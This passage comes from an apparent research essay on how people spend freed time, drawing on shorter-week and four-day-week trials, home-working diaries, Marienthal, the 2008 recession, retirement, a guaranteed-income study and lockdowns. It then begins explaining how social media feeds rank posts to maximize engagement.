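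On workdays, people on shorter hours did 65 fewer minutes of paid and unpaid work combined than before, and spent 53 more minutes on "recovery" activities. The control group showed no similar changes. Barck-Holst (2020), in *Reduced working hours and stress in the Swedish social services*, a doctoral thesis on the trial, reports that the working day became 1 hour 40 minutes shorter, so roughly 35 minutes of that must have gone to unpaid work, though the two figures come from slightly different samples. This is about a third of the freed time, close to the share that Femma's staff spent on household work. People on shorter hours also slept 23 minutes longer on workdays.

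### What counted as recovery

The Swedish results count personal care, meals, rest, leisure, social activities, daytime sleep and a category called "own time" as recovery. Most of the clear increase came in own time, which Barck-Holst's thesis describes as "relaxing hobby activities." The category also included watching television, using a computer, reading and listening to the radio, so an extra hour of practicing the cello would have been recorded the same way as an extra hour of watching a quiz show.

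The diaries also had no separate category for exercise. On days off, people on shorter hours spent more time on a category that included travel, physical activity and culture, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for education and shift work.

Interviews fill only part of the gap. Barck-Holst asked 12 social workers at one agency how they spent their two extra hours a day. Several mentioned exercise or seeing friends, and some mentioned hobbies or chores. Parents said they took more time to make everyday routines playful. Television does not appear in Barck-Holst's summary of their answers, although it was part of the diary category that grew most. People looking back over a year probably remember a tennis match better than an ordinary evening of television.

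Unlike Femma's staff, many of these social workers said they spent more time with friends. They had shorter workdays instead of a free weekday, so their extra time fell closer to the hours when their friends were also free. Twelve interviews cannot establish that this was the reason, but it fits the much larger gap in how much Americans socialize on weekends and on weekdays.

The Swedish researchers found no difference in the effect between men and women, or between people with and without children at home. This makes it less likely that Femma's broad results depend on its nearly all-female staff. It is also consistent with the difference between Femma's parents and its childless employees, because the Swedish diaries would have counted both the parents' television and the childless employees' hobbies as recovery.

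The trial has other weaknesses. The 33 workplaces had volunteered before the random assignment, and 98 of the original 919 employees dropped out after it, mostly because of job changes, parental leave or long-term illness. The analysis of the shorter week included only people who had cut their hours by a quarter. Those left in the analysis may have been the people the shorter week suited best. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have affected how they filled in their diaries.

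The changes in time use appeared by the ninth month and were the same size at the eighteenth. Over that year and a half, there was no sign that people were gradually learning to use leisure better, as Keynes expected them to, though categories this broad could miss some improvements. The trial ended before the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, so it cannot show how much "own time" would now go to a phone.

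## Four-day-week trials and the saved commute

Most of Femma's staff preferred a whole day off to shorter days. Since 2022, several thousand people in company trials have gained a similar day at full pay, usually a Friday. Over the same period, many more people have stopped commuting on some weekdays, which frees about an hour on each of those days. Comparing the two groups helps show whether people use an hour a day differently from a day a week. The evidence is uneven because the trials relied mostly on questionnaires, while the best evidence on commuting comes from time diaries.

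### The largest study

*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The organizations spent about two months cutting meetings and other low-value work, then ran a four-day week for six months without reducing pay.

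On average, burnout fell and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved, but not at 12 control companies that kept their normal hours. According to Allwork.Space's *This Four-Day Workweek Study Proves Less Hours Can Mean More Productivity* (2025), 67 percent of participants felt less burned out after six months, 41 percent reported better mental health and 38 percent slept better. Improvements were largest among people whose own hours fell most.

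Many participants gained less than eight hours a week. In the British pilot of 61 companies, the average week fell from 38 hours to 34, with 71 percent of employees working fewer hours than before, 13 percent the same and 15 percent more (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023, *The Results Are In*). In two earlier trials, mostly in the United States and Ireland, the average week of 495 employees fell from 40.8 hours to 34.8 (Schor, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *The Four Day Week*).

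The six-country study measured how people felt, so it cannot show what they did on Fridays. Fan and colleagues traced the gains mainly to people rating their ability to do their work more highly, having fewer sleep problems and feeling less tired. Better sleep is the closest of these to a finding about time use. The companies had also changed how people worked. Someone may feel less burned out because Friday is free or because a long weekly meeting was cut, and the surveys can't separate the two.

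### Volunteer companies and self-reports

*Nature Human Behaviour* rejected the study before publishing it. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the main objection in March 2024 was that the study had no control group, so any improvement might have come from the season or the passage of time. Fan and colleagues then surveyed employees at 12 companies that had attended an information session but had not joined a trial, and appealed the rejection. Those employees didn't know the surveys were connected to a four-day week. One reviewer still pointed out that the control group made up only about a tenth of the participants and had joined later than most of the trial companies.

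A control group does not solve the problem that the companies volunteered. Veal (2023) argues in *The 4-day work-week* that managers will have judged in advance whether the schedule could work, so the companies that sign up are a biased sample. Those companies may also be richer or treat their staff better. Fan and colleagues accepted that their results probably overestimate the effect on an average company.

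The companies volunteered for the trials, which also affects what we can learn from them about leisure. In the 2022 trials, 72 percent of employees had a degree, almost half were under 35 and only 29 percent had a child at home. More than a third of the companies had no office. These employees have fewer family duties to fill a free Friday than most workers do, and they may have more hobbies.

The second bias comes from self-reports, because employees who want to keep their Fridays off have a reason to tell researchers that the trial is going well. Fan and colleagues replied that people did not simply raise every score. Satisfaction with their time rose by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but satisfaction with money, relationships and life as a whole rose by only 0.5 to 0.8. They also argued that wanting to keep the schedule is itself a sign of benefiting from it. The first argument is fairly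 persuasive, but the second is weaker because people can love a day off without becoming healthier.

Most of the gains were still there after 12 months. The researchers could measure this only at organizations that had kept the four-day week, but more than 90 percent had.

### What smartwatches recorded

A German trial allows a partial check on the self-reports. *The 4-Day-Week in Germany* (Backmann, Hoch and colleagues, 2024) reports on 45 organizations that set out to test a shorter week, two of which dropped out. Average weekly hours fell by just under four. Besides filling in questionnaires, some employees wore smartwatches, as did a control group at organizations that had shortened the week only for some staff.

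In the questionnaires, people reported no significant change in how long they slept, but the watches recorded 38 more minutes of sleep a week in the four-day group than in the control group. They also recorded 24 more minutes a week of moderate or vigorous activity, mainly on Thursdays and Sundays, although many participants had Fridays off. Organizations often chose which teams got the shorter week, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

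The Irish results differ much more. According to Silicon Republic, Irish participants said their sleep rose from 7.02 to 7.72 hours a night. That is 42 minutes more, or almost five hours a week, which would have used up most of the time they gained. They may have been describing how well rested they felt. If the German watch data are more accurate, a day off adds some sleep but leaves several hours for other things.

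### What people did with the day

Schor and colleagues come closest to a full account of the day off. They report that employees gave 4.9 hours to leisure, 3.5 to housework and care, and 2.6 to personal maintenance such as grooming. They describe these as uses of the extra time, but the total of 11 hours is more than anyone gained. The figures must cover most of the waking day. They probably come from diaries of days off, which the research team collected, according to 4 Day Week Global, the nonprofit that organized the trials.

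This makes it hard to say how people used the extra hours. Someone who watches two hours of television every evening would have done so on a working Friday too, but those hours still appear as leisure in the diary for a free Friday. Control companies did not take part in the survey that included the diary, so they provide no comparison either.

Employees also estimated their usual weekly hours before and after the trial. They reported 25 more minutes a week on hobbies, 24 more on exercise and 9 more on volunteering, while commuting fell by almost an hour. Time spent on many other activities did not change. The extra hobby time equalled only about 7 percent of the six-hour cut in the working week. Leisure, which presumably includes television, came first among the uses of the day off, although Schor and colleagues list hobbies first in their summary.

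In the British pilot, University of Cambridge researchers surveyed and interviewed employees. Asked how they used the time, employees' most popular answer by far was "life admin," meaning shopping and household chores, according to *Working a four-day week boosts employee well-being while preserving productivity* (2023). Many said that doing these chores on the day off gave them a proper break at the weekend. Femma's staff also moved their cleaning and ironing to Fridays. If the chores simply move, the extra leisure falls on Saturday and Sunday, and a study of only the day off will miss it.

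The British interviewees also said they did more of what they already enjoyed, such as sport, cooking, music and volunteering. Some developed new interests and others studied for professional qualifications. Most of the extra leisure therefore seems to have gone to existing pursuits, as it did among Femma's staff without children.

### Wanting more time and having it

The British and German researchers also asked people which activities they wanted more time for.

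| Share who wanted more time for it (%) | Britain, before | Britain, after | Germany, before | Germany, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 87 | 54 | 82 | 63 |
| Child care | 59 | 32 | 61 | 39 |
| Housework | 26 | 12 | 41 | 14 |
| Volunteering | 61 | 52 | 41 | 36 |

Backmann and colleagues take falls like these as evidence that people spent more time on hobbies, self-care and friends. Their interviews partly support this, especially for sport, which was the most common hobby. But people may stop wishing for more time either because they have gained an hour or because they no longer feel rushed. The gain of 25 minutes a week in the earlier trials suggests that a modest increase in hobby time can go with a large increase in satisfaction. More than half of the British participants still wanted more time for their hobbies after six months of a shorter week.

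Among German respondents, the share who wanted to spend less time on housework rose from 12 to 32 percent. Chores may have expanded to fill part of the free day, although people may also have begun to resent them more once they had better things to do.

The share of Germans who wanted more time with friends fell only from 70 to 62 percent, while the share who wanted more time with family fell from 64 to 50 percent. Some interviewees met friends for coffee, but another happily described driving alone to the canal at eleven on a Friday morning to lie in the sun while everyone else was at work.

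Travel increased more clearly. Germans took substantially more domestic trips, some to see relatives who live too far away to visit in a two-day weekend. In Britain, 52 percent of employees reported more leisure travel.

### Men, women and second jobs

Interviews at four Danish companies suggest that men and women use the day off differently. Copenhagen Business School's *Four day working week gives more ‘me time’* describes the study, in which Michael Pedersen and two colleagues interviewed 36 people. Men more often mentioned exercise, hobbies or relaxation, while women far more often mentioned shopping, cleaning and laundry. The men also did jobs at home, but these tended to be repairs, gardening or activities with the children, which are easier to put off until another day.

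Pedersen warns that 36 interviews do not support general conclusions. Still, the pattern fits reports from Femma's mostly female staff that their share of the laundry and child care grew under the permanent 32-hour week.

The larger surveys are less clear. Schor and colleagues found that the day off did not change how couples divided housework or child care, though there was weak evidence that men did slightly more with the children. In Britain, Lewis and colleagues report that child care increased more for men than for women, but the division of housework barely changed. These findings can be consistent with the Danish interviews. If a woman does two-thirds of a couple's housework and both partners increase theirs in the same proportion, her share stays the same but she gives up twice as many free minutes as her partner.

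Women may also gain less time to begin with. In the six-country study, they were less likely than men to reduce their hours. People at larger companies and people in Australia and New Zealand were also less likely to reduce theirs.

A four-day week seems to give parents of school-aged children some time alone. The British Sociological Association (2025) reports interviews by four researchers at Birmingham Business School with 32 employees, managers and executives at organizations with a four-day week. Parents of school-aged children described having time to themselves as a completely new relief. Their children are at school on the weekday off, so these parents can have a few hours without paid work or child care. Parents of toddlers don't get those hours unless they pay for child care.

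Several of the 32 people used the day for paid work, including freelance administration and businesses of their own. Some managers worried that this would leave staff too tired for their main job. Schor and colleagues had found in 2022 that people did not use the day off for a second job. One explanation is that their trials lasted only six months, too short a time to build up a list of clients. People are also less likely to report moonlighting in a survey run alongside their employer's trial.

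Others did their ordinary work on the day off. Some of the Danish employees caught up on tasks they used to do at the weekend, so the free time they gained fell on Saturday or Sunday instead of Friday.

### The hour saved by working at home

Working from home frees time without changing contracted hours. In Britain, the share of workers who work mainly or partly from home rose from 14 percent in 2019 to 30 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. Foliano, Riley and Brown (2025), in *The Changing Nature of Work*, used diaries that the Office for National Statistics collected between April 2020 and March 2025 to study how these people spend their days.

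Participants recorded their main activity in ten-minute slots and could add up to five secondary activities. Foliano and colleagues had 4,386 post-pandemic diaries, from November 2022 onward, of weekdays on which people did at least four hours of paid work. They compared people who had worked at home for at least four hours that day with people who had not, adjusting for age, education, income, occupation, number of children and other characteristics.

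| Difference in minutes, home-working day minus other workday | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | −66 | −55 |
| Paid work | −21 | −5 |
| Personal care | −3 | −12 |
| Sleep and rest | +36 | +20 |
| Unpaid work, mainly chores | +26 | +23 |
| Unpaid care | +7 | +7 |
| Fitness and well-being | +11 | +8 |
| Television | −1 | +9 |
| Other leisure | +2 | +4 |
| Social media and browsing | +6 | +3 |

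Men gained about 90 minutes in all and women about 72, mostly from traveling less. Men put 40 percent of that time into sleep and rest and 36 percent into chores and care, compared with 28 percent and 42 percent for women. Both roughly doubled their time on fitness and well-being, from around ten minutes a day.

Men did not watch more television. Foliano and colleagues write that viewing did not change significantly for either sex, but their estimates show a statistically significant rise of 9 minutes for women, only about an eighth of the time women gained.

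Men who worked at home also recorded 20 more minutes of television, fitness and other leisure as a secondary activity during work than other men did, and the difference among women was 17 minutes. For men, the 20 minutes is more than the combined increase in television, other leisure and browsing as main activities.

These figures compare different people on one day each, so some of the differences may have other causes. For example, parents may work at home because a child is ill, and they would have done more care that day anyway. The diaries also don't show how often someone worked from home or what they did the rest of the week. Someone who does the laundry between meetings on Tuesday may have a freer Sunday, just as people with a four-day week do.

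*Time Savings When Working from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero, Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports a different division of the time, based on a survey of workers in 27 countries in 2021 and 2022. The workers saved an average of 72 minutes a day by not commuting, and said they put 40 percent of it into their jobs, 34 percent into leisure and 11 percent into caring for others.

The British diaries show no increase in paid work. They may differ from the survey partly because the pandemic was still affecting work when the survey took place, and partly because of the countries it covered. The survey question may also matter. British home workers are more likely than others to be working between four and five in the afternoon, when some office workers are already traveling home. Someone who works during that hour could truthfully say they spent the saved commute working, even if they had started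 later that morning and worked less in total. The diaries cover the whole day, so they are better evidence of where the time went.

### A whole day or an hour at a time

People seem to spend a similar share of freed time on chores however they gain it. Chores took about a third of the time in the Belgian and Swedish trials and on British men's home-working days, and somewhat more on British women's. "Life admin" was also the first answer people in the British pilot gave when asked how they used the time. Housework and errands can fill free time of any length, whether twenty minutes or a whole morning.

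Sleep depends more on how the time is freed. British men who worked at home slept or rested 36 minutes longer that day, nearly as much as the German four-day group gained over a whole week. A man who did this twice a week and slept no less on other days would gain about twice as much sleep as the Germans did, although he would save less time overall. A commute usually comes just before work, so a person who no longer has one can set the alarm later, while a free Friday allows only one late morning a week.

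A whole day off allows trips that a saved hour doesn't, such as visiting parents in another city, and the rise in travel is one of the clearer results in both the British and the German trials. A day off should also help with hobbies that need daylight or a long stretch without interruptions, such as sailing or restoring furniture, but the trials support this only weakly, since the measured gain in hobbies was 25 minutes a week. A saved hour is enough for a run, which fits the increase in exercise on home-working days.

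There is no good evidence on whether a day off leads to more television than a saved hour does. The company trials published no separate figures for television, and Femma's diaries cover too few people to settle the question. Veal recalls that leisure scholars from the 1930s onward expected people with more free time to take up creative activities, but the main new pastime after the Second World War was television. The companies might have learned whether this would happen again if they had asked employees to keep a full week's diary before and during the trial.

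Veal notes that the press described a large Icelandic trial as a four-day week, although 61 of its 66 workplaces cut the week by only one to three hours. Participants reported more time for family, chores, exercise and themselves, much as people in the four-day trials did.

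## Free time after job loss, retirement or a cash grant

The trials of shorter weeks are the best guide to what people will do if AI shortens their working hours. If AI removes their jobs, they will have the whole week free, usually not by choice and often with less money. The closest cases are unemployment, retirement and guaranteed income. The British lockdowns are a fourth case, in which people had time but could not meet. Comparing the four helps show how much people's use of free time depends on income, choice, status and whether their friends are free too.

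### Marienthal

Marienthal was a factory village about 20 miles southeast of Vienna whose textile mill closed in 1929. Two years later, 367 of its 478 families lived entirely on unemployment relief, according to Beaumont's (1934) review of Lazarsfeld and Zeisl's *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal*. Family incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages. From the end of 1931, a team of Viennese psychologists spent some 120 working days in the village. They collected records on every family, 62 life histories, and time sheets from 80 people, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020).

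*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, found that unemployed people had far more time but did less with it. Loans from the Workers' Library fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had added another village's books and dropped its borrowing charge. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, despite a special rate for the unemployed. Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics fell by only 27 percent, although it cost more than twice as much. The athletic club lost half its members and the glee club 62 percent, even though clubs cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. The cycling club, which helped members with their insurance, lost nobody.

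Price therefore explains little of the decline, but some of it has other causes. The newspaper and club figures start in 1927, two years before the mill closed. Many glee club members were office staff who moved away after the closure, and another 60 people emigrated, probably the more energetic ones. The library figures are also not quite consistent. Jahoda and colleagues write that the library mainly lost readers, but loans per reader fell from 3.23 to 1.60, which would account for the whole drop in loans.

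Many of the men could not fill in every hour of the day on the time sheets. One 33-year-old wrote "In the meantime midday comes around" for an hour of his morning. Others listed a five-minute task for a full hour. The researchers classified each half-day by its main activity instead. In the afternoon, 41 percent of the men mostly sat at home, went for a walk or stood in the street. Another 16 percent were at the Workmen's Club, and 21 percent did little except small chores such as fetching water. Fifteen percent did substantial household work, 5 percent looked after children, and 2 percent did something else, such as listening to the radio or making things.

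The women had lost their factory jobs too, but 85 percent of them spent the morning on housework or washing. Jahoda and colleagues call the women "merely unpaid, not really unemployed." From a hidden window, the team counted how often people stopped while walking down the main street, and 39 of 68 men stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women.

Jahoda and colleagues attribute the men's inactivity partly to the lack of limits on their time. Someone with two free hours in the evening has to decide how to use them, but someone who is free all day can always put things off, and often never does them. One man wrote, "I used to have less time to myself but do more for myself." The men had also lost daily contact with colleagues and any reason to be punctual. One woman wrote that she and her husband now quarreled at lunchtime because he was never home on time.

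The researchers' judgment of what counts as idleness is open to question. About 80 men a day played cards and chess at the Workmen's Club, and the researchers thought this was little different from idleness. But one member's notes describe an evening of tall stories and a good deal of laughter. Stebbins would call this casual leisure, and it may have been the best part of the men's week.

Some activity also recovered. The Theater Club staged four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, although its manager said he now had to force people to act. The wrestling and soccer clubs closed and reopened the following year. A study of only the first few months would have found people even less active than they later became.

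### The 2008 recession

Marienthal had no television, and its people were close to hunger. *Time Use During Recessions* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2011) is a more recent test, based on the diaries of 76,203 Americans aged 18 to 65 from 2003 to 2010.

About half of the hours of paid work lost during the recession went to leisure and 45 percent to household production. These estimates compare time use in 2009 and 2010 with what pre-recession trends would have predicted. Simply comparing national averages before and during the recession is misleading, because leisure was already growing and household production shrinking. In that comparison, paid work fell by 2.1 hours a week and leisure rose by 1.7, which suggests that about 80 percent of the lost hours went to leisure and almost none to household production.

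Extending a six-year trend is itself risky, so their main method compares states. Between 2007–08 and 2009–10, paid work fell by more than 3.6 hours a week in the worst-hit quarter of states and did not fall at all in the least affected quarter. If a national trend affects every state alike, the differences between states should reflect the loss of work. For each activity, the researchers estimated

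Δ*t* = *a* − *β* × Δ*w* + controls

where Δ*t* is the change in a state's average time in the activity, Δ*w* is the change in its paid work, and the controls cover the period and changes in the state's population, home ownership and house prices. The coefficient *β* is the share of each lost hour of work that people put into the activity. Suppose, for illustration, that work falls by three hours in one state and one hour in another, and household production rises by 0.9 hours in the first and 0.3 in the second. The difference is 0.6 hours of chores for two hours of work, so *β* is 30 percent.

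| Share of lost work hours (%) | All periods, 2003–2010 | 2007–08 to 2009–10 only |
|---|---|---|
| Household production, excluding child care | 29 | 36 |
| Child care | 4 | 8 |
| Sleep | 19 | 15 |
| Television | 13 | 6 |
| Socializing | 2 | 7 |
| Other leisure | 18 | 16 |
| Meals and personal care | −1 | 1 |
| Education | 8 | 2 |
| Own health care | 4 | 7 |
| Civic and religious activities | 2 | −2 |
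| Job search | 1 | 0 |
| Informal paid work | 1 | 3 |

Other leisure included exercise and entertainment other than television, such as music and computer use, at about 5 percent of the lost work time each, and hobbies at about 2 percent. The published version, *Time Use during the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013), has the same broad division but puts job search at 2 to 6 percent.

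The shares for individual activities vary widely between periods. Television accounted for about 1 percent of the lost work hours in the first period the study covers, 26 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. The averages for small states are based on few diaries, and the estimates may partly reflect people cutting their hours in order to do something else, rather than the effect of losing work. The split between household production and leisure is steadier. Household production accounted for 35 or 36 percent of the lost hours in the two periods when unemployment changed most.

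The differences between men and women resembled those in Marienthal but were smaller. Women spent 13 percent of their lost work hours on cooking, cleaning and laundry, compared with 7 percent for men. Women also spent a larger share of those hours sleeping. Men spent about 6 percent on education, and women spent none.

These are statewide averages, so they mix people who lost their jobs with people who lost overtime or whose spouse was out of work. Aguiar and colleagues cite earlier work by Burda and Hamermesh, which found that unemployed people spent very little of their extra time on household production, although people in areas with temporarily high unemployment spent about 75 percent of their lost work time on it. If so, a state's extra cooking and repairs may come largely from people who still have jobs, and someone who becomes unemployed may behave differently.

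### Working and not working in 2025

In the 2025 American survey, people without jobs had 2.5 more hours of leisure a day than people with jobs, and spent 64 percent of the extra time watching television. Many of them are retired, so this is a poor guide to working-age adults. It is better to compare adults with and without jobs who live with children under 18, although a few of these are grandparents or grown-up siblings. The table is calculated from the averages that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published for this group.

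| Minutes a day, people without a job minus people with one | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work and related activities | −329 | −311 |
| Housework, cooking, repairs and garden | +22 | +95 |
| Shopping and services | −8 | +30 |
| Care of household members | +33 | +53 |
| Sleep | +68 | +38 |
| Television | +89 | +30 |
| Other leisure and sports | +100 | +31 |

Men without jobs had over three hours more leisure a day than men with jobs, which accounted for 57 percent of the difference in working time. Among women, chores, shopping and care accounted for 57 percent of the difference, and leisure for 20 percent. Women without jobs still tend to have a full day of other work, as they did in Marienthal ninety years earlier.

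The table covers everyone without a job, whether or not they are looking for one, so it does not show what happens to a person who loses a job. Some of the men are ill or disabled, which would raise their sleep and television time, and many of the women left work to look after children.

### Retirement

Retirement frees a similar amount of time, but people expect it, have a pension and don't have to justify not working. Pension ages help isolate its effect on time use. If a pension starts at 60, people just over 60 are much more likely to have retired than people just under 60, but are otherwise much like them. A sudden change in time use at 60 is therefore probably due to retirement. Comparing retired people with workers of the same age would be misleading, because people often retire when their health fails or when they have something else they want to do.

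*Retirement and Home Production* (Stancanelli and Van Soest, 2012) applied this method to time diaries that French couples kept when 60 was the earliest age at which most workers could draw a state pension. Retirement increased the time people spent on household production, more for men than for women. *Understanding the Effect of Retirement on Health* (Eibich, 2015) used pension ages in Germany and found that retired people slept longer and exercised more often.

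Neither result says much about television, hobbies or volunteering. For those, the American survey offers a cruder comparison between people aged 55 to 64 and people aged 65 to 74, some of whom still work. In 2025 the older group had 101 more minutes of leisure a day:

- Television took 68 of those minutes, or two-thirds.
- Reading took 15 minutes, and games and computers took 10.
- Resting and thinking took 7, and sport took 5.
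- Socializing was 7 minutes lower in the older group.

Americans also gave two-thirds of their added leisure after 1965 to television. The two-thirds figure partly reflects generational differences, since people now in their early seventies grew up with television and may have watched more than younger people at every age. Volunteering appears to rise, but from a low level. Among adults with no children at home, those without jobs averaged 10 minutes of volunteering a day, compared with 4 for those with jobs. The gap was larger for lawn and garden care, at 21 minutes compared with 8. Some retired people take up demanding pursuits, but too few do to change the average much.

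### A thousand dollars a month

People who lose their jobs also lose income, whereas a guaranteed income gives people money they can use to work less. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, ran the largest American experiment with one. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers recruited low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois and randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

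The payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 percent. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, and the share with a job or looking for one was 2 percentage points lower. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The reduction for each is roughly 12 minutes a day, much less than a shorter work week or a layoff would free.

The participants' diaries show that recipients spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else, and smaller amounts on travel and managing their finances. Vivalt and colleagues found no clear increase in training or education overall, though younger recipients may have studied more. They conclude that other productive activities did not make up for the lost work.

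An hour with friends, an hour of guitar practice and an hour of video would all count as leisure here, so the rise in leisure does not show whether people used the time well. The payments lasted only three years, which gave participants a good reason to keep a job, so a permanent income might have a larger effect. The participants were also young and poor, and the payments began during the pandemic.

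### An hour alone in lockdown

The British lockdowns freed time for many people at once but stopped them from spending it together. *Study reveals 'drastic changes' in daily routines during UK lockdowns* (Lee and Tipoe, 2021) describes diaries from 766 people for the last month before the pandemic, the first lockdown and the third lockdown, in March 2021. Among people employed both before and during the lockdowns, those without young children worked 28 minutes a day less in the first lockdown than before the pandemic, and 22 minutes less in the third. Those with young children worked 43 minutes less in the first and 32 minutes less in the third.

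By the third lockdown, people without young children had about an hour more solitary leisure a day. Shorter working hours could explain only part of the increase. Some of it probably replaced evenings with friends, and some may have come from less commuting, which the researchers did not count as work. People enjoyed solitary leisure less than before the pandemic. Parents of young children lost almost an hour of leisure a day in both lockdowns, whatever their income.

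People's enjoyment of their activities hardly changed in the first lockdown, but by the third it was about 5 percent lower across all activities. The novelty may have worn off, or a second winter of bad news may have reduced their enjoyment, but either way they did not get better at being alone with practice.

### Income, choice, status and company

**Income.** In Marienthal, families whom the researchers judged "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult. Resigned families had 30, those in despair 25 and apathetic ones 19. This is strong evidence that poverty affects morale, although despair may also make a household worse at getting casual work. Income explains less about how people divided their time, since husbands and wives shared their relief money but spent their days very differently.

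Losing money may push people toward doing things themselves. *Responses of Time-use to Shocks in Wealth during the Great Recession* (Been, Hurd and Rohwedder, 2014) found that older households could make up for only a modest part of their lost wealth by doing more at home. But workers in the Belgian and Swedish trials kept their full pay and still spent about a third of their freed time on chores, close to the recession figure, so lost income can't be the main reason for the extra housework.

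**Choice.** The recession study partly tests whether it matters that people did not choose their free time. When Aguiar and colleagues included only people who still had jobs, 29 percent of the lost work hours went to household production and 54 percent to leisure, compared with 29 and 52 percent in the full sample. So losing some hours and losing a job seem to change a state's time use in similar ways. The test is limited because probably few of those workers chose their shorter hours. The people in the cash experiment did choose to work less, and they also spent most of the freed time on leisure.

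**Status.** Sociologists have long argued that people need work for reasons other than money. Gershuny and Fisher list enjoyment, psychological need, social position and solidarity with others. On the Marienthal time sheets, 52 percent of the men gave their occupation as "unemployed." Those who gave a trade without saying they had work were mostly either young men just out of an apprenticeship or men over fifty. Several women said they would rather be back at the factory, even though they used to do the housework late at night after a full shift. One said it was "not only for the money."

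Gershuny and Fisher also describe the leisured upper class of the nineteenth century, which had free time, money and high standing. Many of its members were busy with science, politics, sport, charity or running estates. This picture is flattering, because novels and biographies record the energetic ones, and Keynes thought the rich of his day had mostly failed at leisure. Still, it suggests that people are more likely to take on demanding unpaid activities that bring respect. In Marienthal, most of the few men who were still busy were handymen or political officials, whom neighbors asked for advice.

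The 2025 survey has the clearest evidence on how much it matters that friends are free at the same time. Most Americans aged 65 to 74 are retired, so their weekdays are as free as their weekends, but they spent 26 minutes a day socializing on weekdays and 49 on weekends and holidays. Their children and younger friends are usually at work on weekdays. People of all ages without jobs spent 32 minutes a day socializing on weekdays and 55 on weekends and holidays.

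Marienthal shows that having other people around is not enough by itself. Almost everybody was free at once, and the men met every day, but the library, the political party and most of the clubs still declined. During the lockdown, by contrast, people had time and often an income but couldn't meet, and they enjoyed their extra leisure less.

### Whether unemployment predicts chosen leisure

Unemployment may be a poor guide to how people would use free time they wanted, because unemployed people have lost money, standing and routine along with their jobs. How an unemployed man in Marienthal spent his days may not help predict how a well-paid engineer would spend Fridays off.

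For the broad division of time, this is wrong. The recession and the trials of shorter weeks give similar results even though one was unwelcome and the other wasn't:

| Share of freed time (%) | 2003–2010, lost work in US states | Shorter weeks at full pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | 29 | About 33 (Belgium and Sweden) |
| Sleep | 19 | About 16 (German smartwatches) |
| Exercise | 5 | About 7 (early four-day trials) |
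| Hobbies | 2 | About 7 (early four-day trials) |

The figures were measured in different ways and the categories don't match exactly, so the small differences mean little. But the share for hobbies was about three times as large in the trials. This is consistent with the trial companies' staff being mostly graduates on full pay, who were more likely to have a hobby already.

Unemployment is a much worse guide to how people feel about their time and whether they keep up activities that need commitment. Staff at Femma felt less pressed in their free time and spent slightly more time reading. In Marienthal people read less, even when the books were free. The difference also depends on how long the free time lasts and what people expect next. Most trial participants knew they had a job to return to. Researchers asked 57 people in Marienthal about their plans for the future. Only 15 had any,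 and only one of those had acted on them.

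## What people do when social media or phone internet is taken away

Shorter weeks, layoffs and pensions gave people more free time but left the products that fill it unchanged. Researchers have also run experiments that leave working hours alone and take away Facebook, TikTok or the phone's internet connection. These experiments show what people do with an evening when the easiest way of filling it is missing, although the minutes released are not freed time in the strict sense. They also bear on the question, left open by the gaming studies, of whether people spend more time on a product because it is better or because its makers have learned to hold their attention.

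### How engagement optimization works

Companies that live on advertising earn more when people look at their products for longer. Most social media feeds pursue this in four steps:

1. When someone opens the app, software collects posts it could show and predicts how the person will respond to each. It estimates the chance of a like, a reply, a share or a long view from what that person and similar users have done before.
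2. The software combines the predictions into one score per post and shows the highest scores first.
3. Engineers try out changes, such as videos that start by themselves, on a random sample of users. If those users spend more minutes in the app or come back more often than everyone else, the company usually keeps the change.
4. The company sells advertisers the space between posts. More minutes mean more advertisements, and more data for the next predictions.

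Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, along with the weight it gave each predicted response. A post's score was the sum of the weights multiplied by the probabilities:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

In the ranking score, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, whether the reply was angry or friendly. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's vacation photo and a 0.2 percent chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.027 = 0.077. If the same user has a 2 percent chance of liking a provocative remark about politics and a 1 percent chance of replying, the remark scores 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.145 and appears first.

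Twitter counted some forms of displeasure, such as reporting a post, which had a weight of −369. But a user who merely regretted half an hour of scrolling sent no such signal. The four steps work whether or not a person wrote the posts, so companies can apply them to AI-generated feeds too.

### Why minutes may not reveal what people want

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and a company that counts minutes of use makes the same inference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a situation in which this inference fails because users have inconsistent preferences. Users decide whether to open an app by weighing it against other things they could be doing, but once they have started, they may impulsively go on to the next post before they have thought about it. The company in the model wants only to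 make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose each of the first ten posts in a session is worth 3 points to a user, who could get 1 point by spending the same time on something else. Those ten posts bring a net gain of 20 points. Later posts are worth nothing, so each one leaves the user 1 point worse off. If the user continues on impulse with probability *p* after the tenth post and each later one, the session lasts an average of *p* / (1 − *p*) extra posts.

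| Chance that impulse carries the user on | Average posts viewed | Net gain to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 11 | 19 |
| 90% | 19 | 11 |
| 96% | 34 | −4 |

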